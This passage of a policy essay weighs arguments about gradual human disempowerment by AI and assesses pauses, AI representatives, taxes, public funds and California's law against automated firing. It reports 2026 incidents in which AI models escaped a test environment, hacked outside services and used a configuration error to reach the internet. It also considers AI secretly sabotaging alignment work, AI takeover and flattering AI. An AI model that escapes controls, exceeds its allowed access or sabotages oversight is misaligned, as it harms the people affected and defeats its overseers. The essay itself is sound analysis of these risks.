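Davidson also doubts that AI systems would remain aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to serve people well, a condition he thinks the hypothesis requires. Millions of AI systems could work on alignment for years, at more than 100 times human speed. If they worked honestly, each generation would help people align the next one more closely. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the main danger would be a takeover by power-seeking AI.

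He allows that the middle condition might last if AI systems merely did what earned approval and tried neither to help nor to hinder alignment research. Kulveit thinks his argument holds even for systems that do what their developers want and resolve conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Davidson replies that he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI were that well aligned. The two disagree about what such systems would lead to, so a clearer definition of alignment would not settle the matter.

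### Davidson's best case for the hypothesis

Davidson then tries to build the strongest version of the argument he has been criticising. He starts by imagining AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. About twenty leading AI companies compete, several rival blocs of countries develop their own systems, and hundreds of smaller firms sell customised versions. The most competitive systems spend part of the resources they control on things nobody values, such as paperclips.

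People adopt beliefs that excuse this. Some decide that AI deserves to pursue its own preferences or to succeed humanity, and others stop caring what happens in twenty years. They choose AI systems that play down the danger and treat warnings as attacks on their status. The sensible minority has to use the same systems to keep its wealth. Eventually, over 99% of what AI produces serves the systems' own aims.

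The people at the top don't stop gradual disempowerment because there are hundreds of them, they live comfortably and they don't expect to die from it. They also can't easily make binding agreements. To check that another country's AI system will keep a promise, a country's own AI would have to inspect that system's training data and code. The other country refuses because it fears the inspecting AI would pass its secrets to a rival.

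Davidson also considers whether the argument holds if alignment is solved. In this scenario, companies know how to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers like it better in the short term. Governments want systems that justify their policies. Eventually even company owners believe their own marketing, and nobody in power has an adviser that will warn them. People who still want the truth may keep their share of the world's wealth, but that share could be under 1%, and they would be outvoted on how to use the rest.

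He finds this scenario more convincing than he expected, but still thinks it is much less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. AI systems have to be truthful wherever customers can check them, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Employees would also want to know the truth, and companies could keep truthful systems for their own use.

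The argument also requires owners' beliefs to change a great deal, and Davidson expects wealthy humans to limit such changes by choosing what they read and watch. He expects that people harmed by AI content would visibly do badly, and that others would copy those who flourished. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what consumers want. He gives the example of anonymous social media accounts, run by people with almost no money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson notes that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. But an owner might care more about the money from popular content than about its effect on people, as clickbait producers already do.

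One commenter compares human owners to the French court, which read Voltaire even though he was hostile to it. Good writers were scarce, so courtiers put up with his opinions for the sake of his wit. AI could make witty writing plentiful, so groups that wanted humans to stay in charge might produce enough to compete for people's attention even if they paid for only 1% of all content. This gives some reason to think owners' beliefs would not drift as far as Davidson's story requires, at least while owners can still choose what to read.

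### Power held by a few

Even if Davidson is right that some people would stay in charge, almost everyone else could still be disempowered. He agrees, and finds this version of the hypothesis much more convincing. Owners and officials could let markets and politics take their course, without planning a coup, while everyone else lost their wages and then their bargaining power.

*The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, warns of this outcome for the vast majority of people, because powerful people and organisations would have less reason to look after anyone whose work they no longer needed. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores a similar scenario, in which AI concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. He presents this as an unlikely but very serious risk.

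Someone who owns nothing would have no influence whether a few people or no people were in charge, so the difference may matter little to her. But it greatly affects what anyone could do about the situation. A human elite can split, change its mind or give in to pressure, and its members may have relatives and friends outside it. Rules against monopolies and coups would also help more if power were likely to end up with a few people rather than AI.

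Her living standards would depend on the elite's goodwill. The elite might well be generous, but nobody else could force them to be. Davidson thinks it would be very cheap for the richest people to keep everyone alive if population growth stayed limited. A commenter worries that some owners would prefer to use the resources differently, for example by moving everyone's minds onto computers to save money, or by replacing people with AI systems that imitate humanity at its best.

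Davidson's critique is therefore strongest against the last of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims, that humanity as a whole would probably end up unable to command resources. It is much weaker against the claim that most people would lose the influence that comes from institutions needing them.

### An AI representative for everyone

People might avoid both outcomes by using AI to defend the influence they still have. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) proposes this in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, a post he wrote in about an hour and a half. Every person would have an AI representative that is loyal to them, advises them and acts on their behalf.

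The hammer company's former purchasing manager, for example, might have a pension, a few shares and a vote. Her representative could invest her savings as skilfully as a bank invests its own money. It could warn her if the company's shareholders were losing control of its management, or if a proposed law would make her vote worthless. It could also tell her when she seemed to be making a mistake by her own standards, unless she asked it not to. Greenblatt thinks this would solve most of the problem if everybody had such a representative before losing their influence, and if the representatives were as capable as the AI systems others used.

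People would also need to know that their representative was loyal to them and not to the company that made it. Greenblatt therefore proposes "mandatory interoperability", which would require AI companies to let other firms retrain their most capable models, with much deeper access than ordinary customers get. Inspectors could check that the access was genuine, or the companies could give copies of their models to secure third parties that would provide it. Many firms could then compete to sell the most loyal version.

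The AI companies would still earn money from their models, much as a telephone company can own the lines while other companies sell services over them. They could not use their terms of service to control what customers did, although everyone would need safeguards against uses such as making biological weapons. Greenblatt also wants companies to release new models more often, so that the public's AI is not far behind the models they use themselves.

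One commenter on Greenblatt's post doubts that letting others retrain AI models would help. The commenter says that models already try to be helpful, and that retraining wouldn't change the large profits and better systems that make AI companies more powerful than the public. Another replies that competition between sellers could lower prices, and that supervised retraining would let the public use models too dangerous to release openly.

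Unequal computing power is a harder problem. One commenter imagines that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, represents him while the government runs tens of thousands of copies of a far better system. He expects the government would persuade his representative of whatever it wanted. Loyalty would not help much if the representative came to believe bad arguments. Greenblatt's proposal assumes that people's representatives would be competitive, but even if everyone could use the same model, a government or a large company could afford to run many more copies for much longer.

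Somebody would also have to provide representatives to people who could not pay for them. Another commenter doubts that such a system could stay honest, because it would threaten everyone who wanted more power. A government might impose a reasonable-sounding rule that all representatives obey the law before their users, and then change the law. Someone else answers that powerful groups rarely agree. Politicians, companies and parties would compete to corrupt or protect the system, and if several of them had strong AI, none could easily take the system over. Greenblatt's network of competing sellers might be harder to capture than a single public provider, but it would still depend on the state to enforce access.

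Representatives that are each loyal to one person might also make conflict worse. One commenter expects them to create huge coordination problems unless they have a way to reach agreement that works at least as well as existing institutions. In Duvenaud's analogy, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Each monkey has a loyal human representative, some better than others. Companies and governments keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. Their representatives understand what is happening but gradually lose influence to people who spend all their time building wealth for themselves.

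The most basic objection is that an AI representative can do little for someone who has nothing to bargain with. A commenter asks how one would help a manual worker who owns nothing of value and whose job a robot does better. It could explain how weak his position is, but that wouldn't give him any bargaining power. He may still have a vote, and his representative could help him organize with other voters, but only while elections still decide who governs. People with the least property would therefore need representatives earliest, and Greenblatt is unsure whether good ones would arrive before much of the disempowerment had happened.

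## What would a pause stop, and what would it leave running?

If every AI developer stopped training new models tomorrow, the hammer company's software would keep placing orders. The company could buy more of the same software for its accounts department, and its rivals could adopt the software too. How much a pause would help therefore depends on what it stops, how long it lasts, and how much human work AI can already do when it begins.

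### Three kinds of pause

The smallest kind of pause is a company pause, in which one developer suspends some of its own training. Joe Carlsmith calls this individual restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*; he works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself there. Without anyone's permission, a company that is ahead can slow down until its rivals catch up, or it can drop out of the race and fall behind. But its rivals keep training, and its customers can switch to them.

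Governments could instead agree on an international cap on the computation used to train any one model, but a cap alone would slow progress more than stop it. Developers could still train models below the cap, and better methods would let them get more out of the same computation. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, a model trained at the cap would match one that needs about 180 times as much computation today. Methods would probably improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

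An indefinite halt would restrict research as well. One of the most detailed proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it soon. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress for as long as necessary, potentially for decades. The 2025 version of *An International Agreement* includes the text of a draft treaty, with these main limits:

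- **New models.** Developers may not use more than 10^24 calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros) to train a model. That is about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors monitor any training run above a hundredth of the limit.
- **Existing models.** Developers may train them further, but with no more than a tenth of the computation allowed for a new model. Methods that leave the model itself unchanged, such as writing better prompts, don't count as training.
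- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen such chips running at full speed would take about two years to reach the training limit, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be very slow.
- **Research.** Governments ban work that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

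The agreement deliberately leaves existing AI in use. It also exempts safe, specialised systems, such as self-driving cars. Both choices are reasonable in a treaty against superintelligence, but a lorry driver could still lose his job, and the bargaining power that came with it, even if every country obeyed the treaty.

David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, would go further. In an interview with Henri Mattila, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he says the simplest approach is probably to get rid of giant AI data centres, recent AI chips and the advanced techniques for making them. People would keep ordinary computers and phones. Because the same chips both train models and run them for customers, this would also remove much of the AI that firms already use.

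| | New training | Improvement of existing models | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company pause** | One company suspends the runs it chooses | Continues at rivals, and partly at the company itself | Continues |
| **International cap on training compute** | Continues below the cap, with better methods each year | Continues below the cap | Continues |
| **Indefinite halt, as MIRI drafts it** | Only small runs with approved methods | A limited amount of further training, and any amount of better prompting | Continues |
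| **Krueger's removal of AI chips** | Nearly stops | Nearly stops | Shrinks to what ordinary computers can run |

So diffusion, the spread of existing AI through firms, governments and daily life, continues under every option except Krueger's.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI suspended parts of its work at least three times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first. The company withdrew some employees' access to a model trained for long-running tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. It then used those failures to design better tests.

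The August pause was larger. In July, OpenAI's models had broken out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs continued.

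The post does not mention withdrawing any product from sale, and the company kept expanding. OpenAI's newsletter *Pacing our model development* also announced that the company had joined a project to build about 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in Ohio. OpenAI offered the state's students up to $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, according to the news agency AFP.

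Later that month, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and suspended internal use of them with tools, such as programs that let a model run code. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, although the company only disclosed this on 23 October. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, internal use resumed the same day as training.

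Anthropic did not stop when OpenAI did in August. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of the month, however, Anthropic said in a post on its alignment and security work that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

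These pauses show that AI companies will interrupt valuable work without a law that forces them to, at least when their own systems are breaking into other people's computers. Each pause dealt with a security problem and ended within weeks, so together they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop because its customers were replacing too many staff. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that at the August briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". A company that expects similar development elsewhere has a strong reason to keep its pauses short.

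The August pause may even have led OpenAI to delegate more work to AI. The company wrote that it expects AI models to "soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". In September it used teams of AI agents to test its defences before resuming training. The agents found flaws that nobody had known about, so this may well be the best way to secure its computers. But a company that pauses to make its AI more trustworthy will probably delegate more to it afterwards.

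### AI keeps spreading

In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If that share kept rising at the same pace, just over half of American firms would use AI after five years, even if nobody trained a better model in that time. McKinsey, a consultancy, found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier.

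That projection is probably too high for a world with a pause. Some firms presumably adopted AI in those eight months because newer models could do things that older ones couldn't, and a pause would remove that reason. McKinsey also found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their earnings, the same share as the year before, so many firms have not yet reorganised much of their work around AI.

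A pause would give companies time to make better use of the AI models they already have. In the first year, a hammer company's software might only draft steel orders for a manager to approve. In the second, the company might connect it to the warehouse and to its suppliers' price lists, and in the third, give it a limited amount of extra training on ten years of past orders. The underlying model would be the same one the company had when the pause began, but by then it might order steel well enough for the company to stop requiring the manager's approval.

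Krueger calls this pressure "adopt or die". He doubts that the people who get richest by handing decisions to AI will really control how their money is spent. The pressure can continue without better models every year, as long as existing models are good enough to give an advantage to firms that haven't fully used them.

### What happens when it ends?

A temporary pause leaves the reasons for delegating in place. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The hammer company and its rivals would then face the same choice as before, but with better software available.

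A pause could also backfire, Carlsmith notes, if progress builds up while AI development is on hold and then hits a society that hasn't adapted to it. The change might be more sudden than it would have been without a pause. For example, developers might have three years' worth of new ideas and chips to use as soon as the restrictions ended. Firms that would have automated one department at a time might then automate several at once, before their workers or governments could respond.

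Carlsmith therefore thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. He prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability and let developers continue once they meet a safety standard. Scher and colleagues also set conditions for lifting the halt they propose, which might include a field of alignment research with years of success, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. They add that world leaders "may also wish" to require progress on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power.

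Those optional conditions matter most for gradual disempowerment. If governments lifted the halt as soon as researchers had solved alignment, firms would get highly capable and obedient AI systems all at once. They would no longer have a reason to keep people in charge for fear of AI mistakes, and nothing else would necessarily have changed. The halt would have prevented a takeover by misaligned AI but only postponed gradual disempowerment.

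Waiting would also delay the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might cure diseases or reduce other dangers. Carlsmith discusses an analysis in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today and concludes that they would benefit from a delay of a few years at most. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations. He assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year, and that humanity runs a 0.1% risk each year of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points.

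Alignment researchers could plausibly achieve that for several years, because they would be working on alignment throughout. It is less clear that anyone would be working on gradual disempowerment. If governments paused AI for five years and did nothing to protect people's influence over institutions, the pause would postpone gradual disempowerment by up to five years without making it less likely. Nobody seems to have estimated how quickly institutions could improve during a pause, so we can't yet use the calculation to work out how long a pause for this purpose should last.

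### Why would anyone agree to stop?

Gradual disempowerment is largely a failure to coordinate, and an international pause requires a great deal of coordination. A reader of Greenblatt's post on AI representatives asked why so few people had considered simply banning some forms of AI. Another commenter replied that bans and pauses have to be "incentive compatible", meaning that each party must find it in its own interest to join and comply. The second commenter worried less about enforcement, since governments could use force, than about why governments would agree to a ban at all.

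Carlsmith thinks people often exaggerate this difficulty because they assume that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between the two hammer companies. But racing to build superintelligence might kill everyone, including the winner, so a country may have good reason not to race if its rival doesn't.

He imagines two countries that could each build superintelligence. Each expects a 50% chance of extinction if it gets there first and a 60% chance if its rival does, because it trusts its own safety work more. If both go slowly, the eventual risk is 10%. To turn this into a game, suppose that each country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 50, a shared future at 75 and extinction at 0, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. Each country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

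| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country goes slowly** | 67.5 | 20 |
| **Country rushes** | 50 | 35 |

If the rival rushes, the country does better by rushing too. But if the rival goes slowly, the country gets 67.5 by going slowly and 50 by rushing, so once both are going slowly, neither has a reason to change. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone takes part. The countries still need to trust each other, but they don't need to act against their own interests.

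This works only because the countries fear extinction. Without that risk, a country does better by rushing whatever its rival does. It gets 100 instead of 75 if the rival goes slowly, and 75 instead of 50 if the rival rushes. Gradual disempowerment would lower the value of all these outcomes, but governments would probably care less about it than about extinction, because the harm would come later and the country that rushed would get the economic benefits first.

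Fear of an AI takeover might therefore persuade governments to accept a halt when concern about gradual disempowerment could not, and the halt would hold back both risks. But Carlsmith warns that one government that doesn't believe in the danger may race regardless of what the others do. Scher and colleagues say that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

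An agreement on training would at least involve fewer parties than an agreement on use. Governments would mainly need to control a small number of AI developers, chip makers and data centres. Carlsmith notes that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. A society that can't get ordinary companies to keep requiring human sign-off might still manage to close a few hundred data centres, much as countries have limited the number of nuclear weapons without being able to stop people fighting.

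### Who would control a halt?

A halt strong enough to work could also be dangerous. The draft treaty's governing council would initially have two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. Inspectors would have access to large data centres, intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips, and governments would interview researchers to check that they weren't working on banned topics. Mattila, who is sceptical of the more extreme predictions about AI, thinks such measures would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private companies, and wants a much more convincing account of how AI would cause a catastrophe before accepting them.

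Carlsmith worries less about regulation within a country than between rival countries. A national AI regulator could work like an aviation authority, which can ground an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft itself. Regulation between rivals is harder because no neutral body exists that both would trust with their secrets. If American developers had to prove to an international panel that their next model was safe, the American government would expect the details to reach China. Merging everyone's work into a single project could get around this, but whoever ran that project might become extremely powerful.

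He also thinks that governments could monitor chips fairly well but would struggle to detect secret research into better algorithms. He calls the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing such research "extremely scary in itself". He warns people who support restraint because of alignment not to assume that it helps with other risks in the same way. His warning matters here because a system for watching researchers and computers could reduce people's influence over the state even while it preserved their jobs.

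Supporters of a halt can fairly reply that the alternatives also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues argue that if companies continue on their present course, perhaps one to ten people could control the most powerful technology in history. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance rates the risk of permanent authoritarian rule as relatively low if countries jointly build the means to stop AI, and as more severe if one country wins the race and then imposes a halt on the others.

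Krueger compares a halt with a law requiring people to stay involved in important decisions. AI is software, and he expects freely available versions of any system to appear within about a year. Enforcing such a law everywhere would therefore require a government to watch what people do on their own computers, which he thinks would be dangerous and likely to fail. Enforcing a halt would mean monitoring chip factories and data centres, which would intrude much less into ordinary life. His comparison is weaker for rules that cover only large companies, because tax authorities and safety inspectors already check what those companies do without watching every private computer.

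People could also resist abuses by the government enforcing a halt if it began while that government still needed the cooperation of taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Inspectors enforcing the halt would be much more dangerous in a country where machines had already replaced the police. That is a reason to prefer an early halt, though a government might get used to its new powers and keep them after the halt ended.

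### The case for stopping early

The hypothesis assumes, among other things, that AI will compete with people at nearly all mental work. The strongest argument for a halt is that it would prevent this. If nobody trains systems that capable, employers and governments will continue to need people. Existing AI might still replace many translators and junior programmers, but those workers could move into work it can't do.

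Korinek and Suh's model of wages gives this some support. In the model, if a halt fixed the share of tasks that machines could do while human work was still scarce, continued investment in equipment would raise wages. A real halt would not fix the share exactly, because firms could adapt existing AI models to more tasks. But it would probably slow the increase a great deal, and in Korinek and Suh's model a slow increase allows wages to keep growing.

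Scher and colleagues want a pause to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people use it as well as who trains new ones, which would require more invasive measures. Timing matters in the same way for systems that could replace most workers. A ban on training would do little for the purchasing manager if software that could do her whole job, and any other job she might move to, were already on sale.

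As of late 2026, a halt would probably still come in time for most people. Even at Anthropic, people still direct the research. Krueger expects superhuman AI within about four years and superhuman robots perhaps four years after that. He also argues that stopping gets harder every year, as AI companies grow richer, more chips come into use and more of society depends on AI. If he is roughly right, governments that wait for clear evidence of gradual disempowerment may halt AI too late to prevent it.

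The second half of the argument is that people could use a pause to prepare for AI's effects on society. MIRI writes that a long moratorium would allow time to adjust to widespread disruption of work, and Scher and colleagues think world leaders would want years, at least, to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Krueger wants to use the time to settle the technical and social questions properly, "instead of just having to slap some stuff together". Carlsmith says time might help people integrate AI in ways that preserve checks and balances. Voters could see what existing AI does to jobs and elections before deciding whether to allow anything stronger, and they would still have the bargaining power to insist on changes.

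Krueger (2026) says the main action needed now is an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He says other measures may reduce the risk of extinction, but "not to an acceptable level". He includes gradual disempowerment among the ways people could go extinct, so he sees a ban as the best available response to it too.

Carlsmith supports serious efforts to make a halt possible, and thinks a large coalition could probably prevent anyone from building potentially world-ending AI for at least a few years. But he doubts it could do so for decades, because algorithms would keep improving in secret and governments might leave the agreement. He also thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and disagrees with campaigners who want people to give up on alignment research.

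An early halt would protect some kinds of human influence better than others. It would do most for workers, because people would keep the jobs that are hardest to automate. It would do less to limit the state, since governments could keep using specialised AI for surveillance and perhaps for weapons. It would probably do least for culture, because chatbots that write, advise and keep people company already exist, and the agreement would not stop people from spending more time with them each year.

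### Which pauses are not enough?

Pauses by individual companies are clearly not enough. When OpenAI stopped training for eleven days, this made no noticeable difference to how many decisions a hammer company could hand over to AI, and a company that stopped for good would mostly lose customers to its competitors. A cap on training compute alone is not enough either, unless governments keep lowering it as algorithms improve. A pause that begins after AI can already replace most workers would also be insufficient, however long it lasts.

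The argument is much less convincing against an early, enforced halt that continues until both institutions and AI systems are ready. During the halt, existing AI would continue to spread and some people would lose influence, but firms and governments would probably still need most people. Removing AI chips, as Krueger proposes, would go further and reverse some of the delegation to AI that has already happened. The better objections to these proposals are that governments may never agree to them, may be unable to maintain them, or may abuse the powers they need to enforce them.

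If Carlsmith is right that a halt would probably last years and not decades, supporters and critics of a halt need many of the same laws and institutional changes. During a five-year halt, people would keep most of their bargaining power and could use it to pass laws and change institutions so that they remained influential once more capable AI arrived. If the halt ended before they had done so, they would be no better protected than before, and the hammer company would have had five more years to learn to manage without its purchasing manager.

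## Which economic and political safeguards are proposed, and would they hold?

If the hammer company wanted to replace its purchasing manager with AI, a government could make that expensive, allow it but give her a share of the profits, or require a person to approve certain decisions whatever the cost. Kulveit and colleagues propose safeguards of all three kinds, and *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, combines several of them into a political programme. But companies and countries with fewer safeguards may win business from those with more.

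### Taxes on AI

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a progressive tax on revenue from AI, which would pay for redistribution and subsidise human work in important sectors. A tax could also discourage companies from replacing people with AI, but it can't easily do that and raise money for these programmes at the same time.

Suppose the ordering software works well, as in the original game, but the government charges each hammer company 5 for removing human sign-off. The charge has the same effect as mistakes costing 5 did when the software was unreliable. By keeping sign-off, a company gets 10 instead of 9 if its rival also keeps it, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival removes it. Both companies therefore keep sign-off and get 10 each.

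The government raises no money this way, because neither company pays. If it charges 3 instead, both companies remove sign-off, pay the charge and are left with 5 each. The government then has money to redistribute, but nobody checks the orders. Real companies differ from one another, so a real tax would raise some money and prevent some delegation. But a government that relied on the money would have a reason to keep the tax low enough for companies to go on automating.

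The type of tax also matters. If the government took half of all profits, every number in the original game would halve and removing sign-off would still be the better choice. A tax has to fall on replacing people. In the layoff model with seven firms, for example, a tax of $30 on each automated task would reduce the share of tasks that each firm automates from 65% to 35%, the best level for the firms as a group.

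Now suppose that the rival is in another country and pays no charge. The taxed company's payoff comes first.

| | Foreign rival keeps sign-off | Foreign rival removes sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| **Taxed company keeps sign-off** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **Taxed company removes sign-off** | 9, 4 | 3, 8 |

The foreign company does better by removing sign-off, whatever the taxed company does. The taxed company still does better by keeping sign-off, so it gets 4 and its rival gets 14, compared with 8 each without the tax. The purchasing manager still approves every order, but there are far fewer of them, and her employer has a strong reason to lobby against the tax or move abroad.

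The government could also charge foreign companies, in proportion to the share of their sales made in its market. If the rival sold all its hammers there, removing sign-off would cost it the full 5, more than the 4 it would gain, so it would keep sign-off. If it sold only half of them there, it would pay 2.5 and still gain by removing sign-off. The full charge would then have to be more than 8 for the rival to keep sign-off.

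The European Union's carbon border charge, which has applied to imported steel and some other goods since the start of 2026, is a precedent. But officials can estimate a steelworks' emissions fairly well. They would find it much harder to check whether someone in a foreign office had read an order before approving it.

### Public funds and dividends

Drago and Laine want governments to prepare for a world in which many people's work has little economic value. A government could set up a fund that owned part of every highly automated company and had to pay a fixed percentage of its income to citizens. Or the constitution could require the government to meet everyone's basic needs. Drago and Laine expect such payments to keep businesses that serve ordinary people open and to help some recipients start their own.

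A fund has an important advantage over a tax on delegation because its income grows when companies automate, so the government doesn't have to hold them back. It would also help people with no assets, which even the best AI investment adviser could not do.

The government could instead give each citizen shares to keep or sell. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up with much of the country's industry. Drago and Laine cite Russia's rapid transition as an example of how quick economic change can concentrate power. A fund in which citizens can't sell their stakes avoids this problem, but whoever votes with the fund's shares would have great power over the economy.

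Kulveit and colleagues object more fundamentally that redistribution can cause burden shifting, in which protecting human influence in one system means relying more heavily on another that is itself under pressure. Suppose a million workers each pay $15,000 a year in tax. If they all stopped working, the government would lose $15 billion a year. Now suppose AI replaces them, and the government taxes AI companies to pay each former worker $30,000 a year. They no longer have taxes to withhold, and the government could save $30 billion a year by cutting them off. They may be at least as comfortable as before, but the leverage has moved from the citizens to the state.

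The best reply is that people who live on state payments can still vote, and often use their votes effectively. British governments, for example, have raised the state pension by at least 2.5% in almost every year since 2011, although most pensioners don't work and can't strike. But pensioners have allies among workers, who expect to retire one day and many of whom have retired parents. It is unclear whether a society with few workers would treat its dependants as well.

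Alaska is a closer test. It pays for much of its government with oil money, has no state income or sales tax, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. According to the theory of burden shifting, Alaskans should have lost much of their influence over the state government, but they still vote out governors and defend the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on the state budget.

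The dividend was still vulnerable to cuts. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it. The next year, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend had to compete for funding with everything else in the state budget. Alaska is also part of a larger democracy, whose constitution and courts protect its residents and whose government does tax their income. So Alaska shows that payments can give voters something to defend, but not that a whole country could safely rely on this arrangement.

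Norway's sovereign wealth fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. It helps pay for public services rather than sending cheques to individuals. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil, so it has never stopped depending on its taxpayers. Its experience is good evidence that a democracy can manage a huge public fund honestly, but we can learn little from it about a state that no longer needs its people's work.

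Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those with relatively strong democracies did not. This is more encouraging for today's established democracies than for other countries.

The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, show how much this threat can matter. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most of its people remained extremely poor. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect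 people from a state with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

A fund is therefore most likely to last if a democracy sets it up early, while the government still needs its citizens and they can insist on strong legal protection for it. Even then, it would mainly protect their income, and any influence over the state would have to come from their votes.

### Keeping ownership in human hands

Drago and Laine would ban AI systems from owning assets or shares, sitting on company boards and serving as senior executives. They admit this sounds silly now, but they want to settle the principle before companies try to give these roles to AI. Kulveit and colleagues also mention limits on AI ownership and participation in markets.

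Companies would have little reason to evade the ban on ownership because, as Davidson pointed out, they can compete just as well when their profits go to human shareholders. The ban would also stop AI-directed assets from gradually outgrowing human-directed ones.

A ban on AI directors and executives is easier to evade. A company could appoint a human director who signs whatever the software recommends. Legal responsibility might encourage her to read the documents, but a rival whose directors signed faster would have an advantage. The human owners would still be entitled to the profits and could in principle dismiss the director or replace the software, but they might know little about what the company was doing.

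Another risk is that a small country might let AI systems own companies to attract business, much as some countries register foreign ships under lax rules. Other governments could respond by refusing to let such companies own property or enforce contracts on their territory. A government with a large market could do this alone, which makes the ban easier to defend than a tax on missing signatures. But the ban would not stop legitimate human owners from handing every decision to AI.

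### California's law against "robo bosses"

Some governments already require that humans, not just automated systems, make certain decisions. On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, California employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the result if it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

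National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of an AI system that checks timecards and reports that an employee is often absent. A human reviewer finds from her file that she was on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the report to punish her. Employers must also tell workers when they have relied primarily on such a system. According to ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026), the state labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can all enforce the California law.

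The law doesn't define "primarily", so employers can argue that the software was only one factor among several. An earlier version would have required the reviewer to investigate independently, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law lets the reviewer use the same data as the software, so if the timecards are wrong, she may confirm the mistake.

Newsom had vetoed a much broader bill in 2025. It would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The veto fits Kulveit and colleagues' expectation that limits become harder to maintain as they cost more. But California did pass a law restricting businesses in ways most other states don't, and several of those states are considering similar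 laws.

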